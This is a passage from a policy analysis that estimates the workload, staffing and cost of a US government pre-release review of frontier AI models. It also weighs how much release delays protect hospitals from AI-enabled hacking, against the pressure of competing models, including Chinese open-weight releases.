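### How many reviews, and who would do them

The number of reviews depends almost entirely on which releases trigger one. A narrow trigger might cover only models with dangerous abilities. If six developers each released three such models a year through an interface, and two of those 18 also came out as weights, the agency would have 20 reviews a year. A broad trigger might cover every large general-purpose model and its significant updates. With 40 developers and ten releases or updates each, the agency would have 400 reviews. If the law also covered versions that users had altered,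 the number would be unmanageable, since Hugging Face hosts more than two million models.

Suppose a simple review takes 20 weeks of one person's work and a contested one takes 100, and that each employee works 45 weeks a year at a full cost of $250,000:

| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 20 | 400 |
| Share contested | Half | One in ten |
| Staff needed | About 27 | About 250 |
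| Annual cost | About $7 million | About $62 million |

If contested reviews took twice as much work, reviews under the narrow trigger would require about 49 people. The estimates leave out computing costs, which could be large, and the time other agencies and hospitals would spend.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could not handle the broad trigger with funding near its past level. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That would pay for 40 people at the assumed cost, and CAISI has other work to do. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The broad trigger would require an office closer in size to the British institute, but CAISI might be able to handle the narrow one if Congress roughly doubled the fiscal 2024 amount.

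The broad trigger would also cost about as much as the total federal funding for the 59 state preservation offices. With that money, the offices handle about 250 times as many reviews as the broad trigger would require, although federal agencies and builders pay for most of the survey work on the projects they review.

Annual averages understate the agency's peak workload, because developers often release models within weeks of each other. With ten contested reviews a year of 114 days each, about three would be running on a typical day, but six could easily overlap. The agency would then have to delay some reviews or test less carefully. It would also struggle to hire, since the developers it reviews pay far more for the same skills.

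Developers could pay for the reviews. Under the narrow trigger, a review would cost about $330,000 on average, a little more than an hour's revenue for a model that earns $200 million a month. The fee should go to the Treasury and the agency's budget should come from Congress, so that the agency doesn't lose money by offending a developer.

### What a delay buys

A delay of a given length can do much more to give hospitals time to prepare than to slow AI development. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of this delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive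 two to three days later.

That is about 6% of the six weeks. A small number is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals can keep training. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research progresses, so it is much less certain than the length of the delay.

A pre-release review would probably do even less to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, since the developer would already have trained the model and could use it to build the next one. Rules on training and internal deployment would be a better way to gain time for research on controlling AI.

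Delaying a release can shorten a hospital's exposure to a flaw by nearly the full length of the delay. If the small hospital that would otherwise be exposed for 55 days gets the fix at the start of a six-week delay, it is exposed for only 13. The delay doesn't help the hospital if nobody tells it about the flaw until the launch.

Delay would also harm the company and the security teams waiting to use the model. If the contested review held the example model until May 9, the company would lose about $460 million in revenue. With the shorter deadlines and the same January 15 filing, the review would end on March 15 and the company would lose about $93 million.

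### Competitors who don't wait

Holding back one model protects hospitals only until someone else releases an equally dangerous one. If the example model is 40 days ahead of its nearest unreviewed rival, a 60-day delay protects hospitals for at most 40 days, and the company loses its lead. The agency should consider this before asking for a later release date. The problem is manageable among American developers because they would all face the same review, although a company in a contested review could still lose customers to a rival whose review was simple.

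Foreign developers are harder to deal with. The best downloadable models come from China, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. A review of a few weeks would not erase that lead, but a four-month review of every major release might use up much of it. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American startups and large companies were already adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

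American companies that publish weights could suffer most, since they compete directly with those models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, pitching it as an American alternative. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

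The added-risk test would spare many such models a long wait. If Ergo were no better at hacking than the available Chinese weights, the agency could find no adverse effect and finish in a few weeks, or clear the model under a class-wide agreement. The example model's weights would not qualify for either route in September if nothing comparable was available. Developers would have reason to exaggerate the abilities of their rivals' models, so the agency would need to test the foreign models itself.

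The agency can't make a Chinese developer consult American hospitals, but once a model's weights were public, it could run the same hacking tests without anyone's permission. It could do this within days of the release and warn whoever runs the affected software. That warning would come later than one for an American model, and criminals would already have the weights while hospitals were installing fixes. Congress could require American cloud companies to wait for the test results before selling access to the model. This would slow its spread among ordinary customers but wouldn't stop criminals who had downloaded their own copies.
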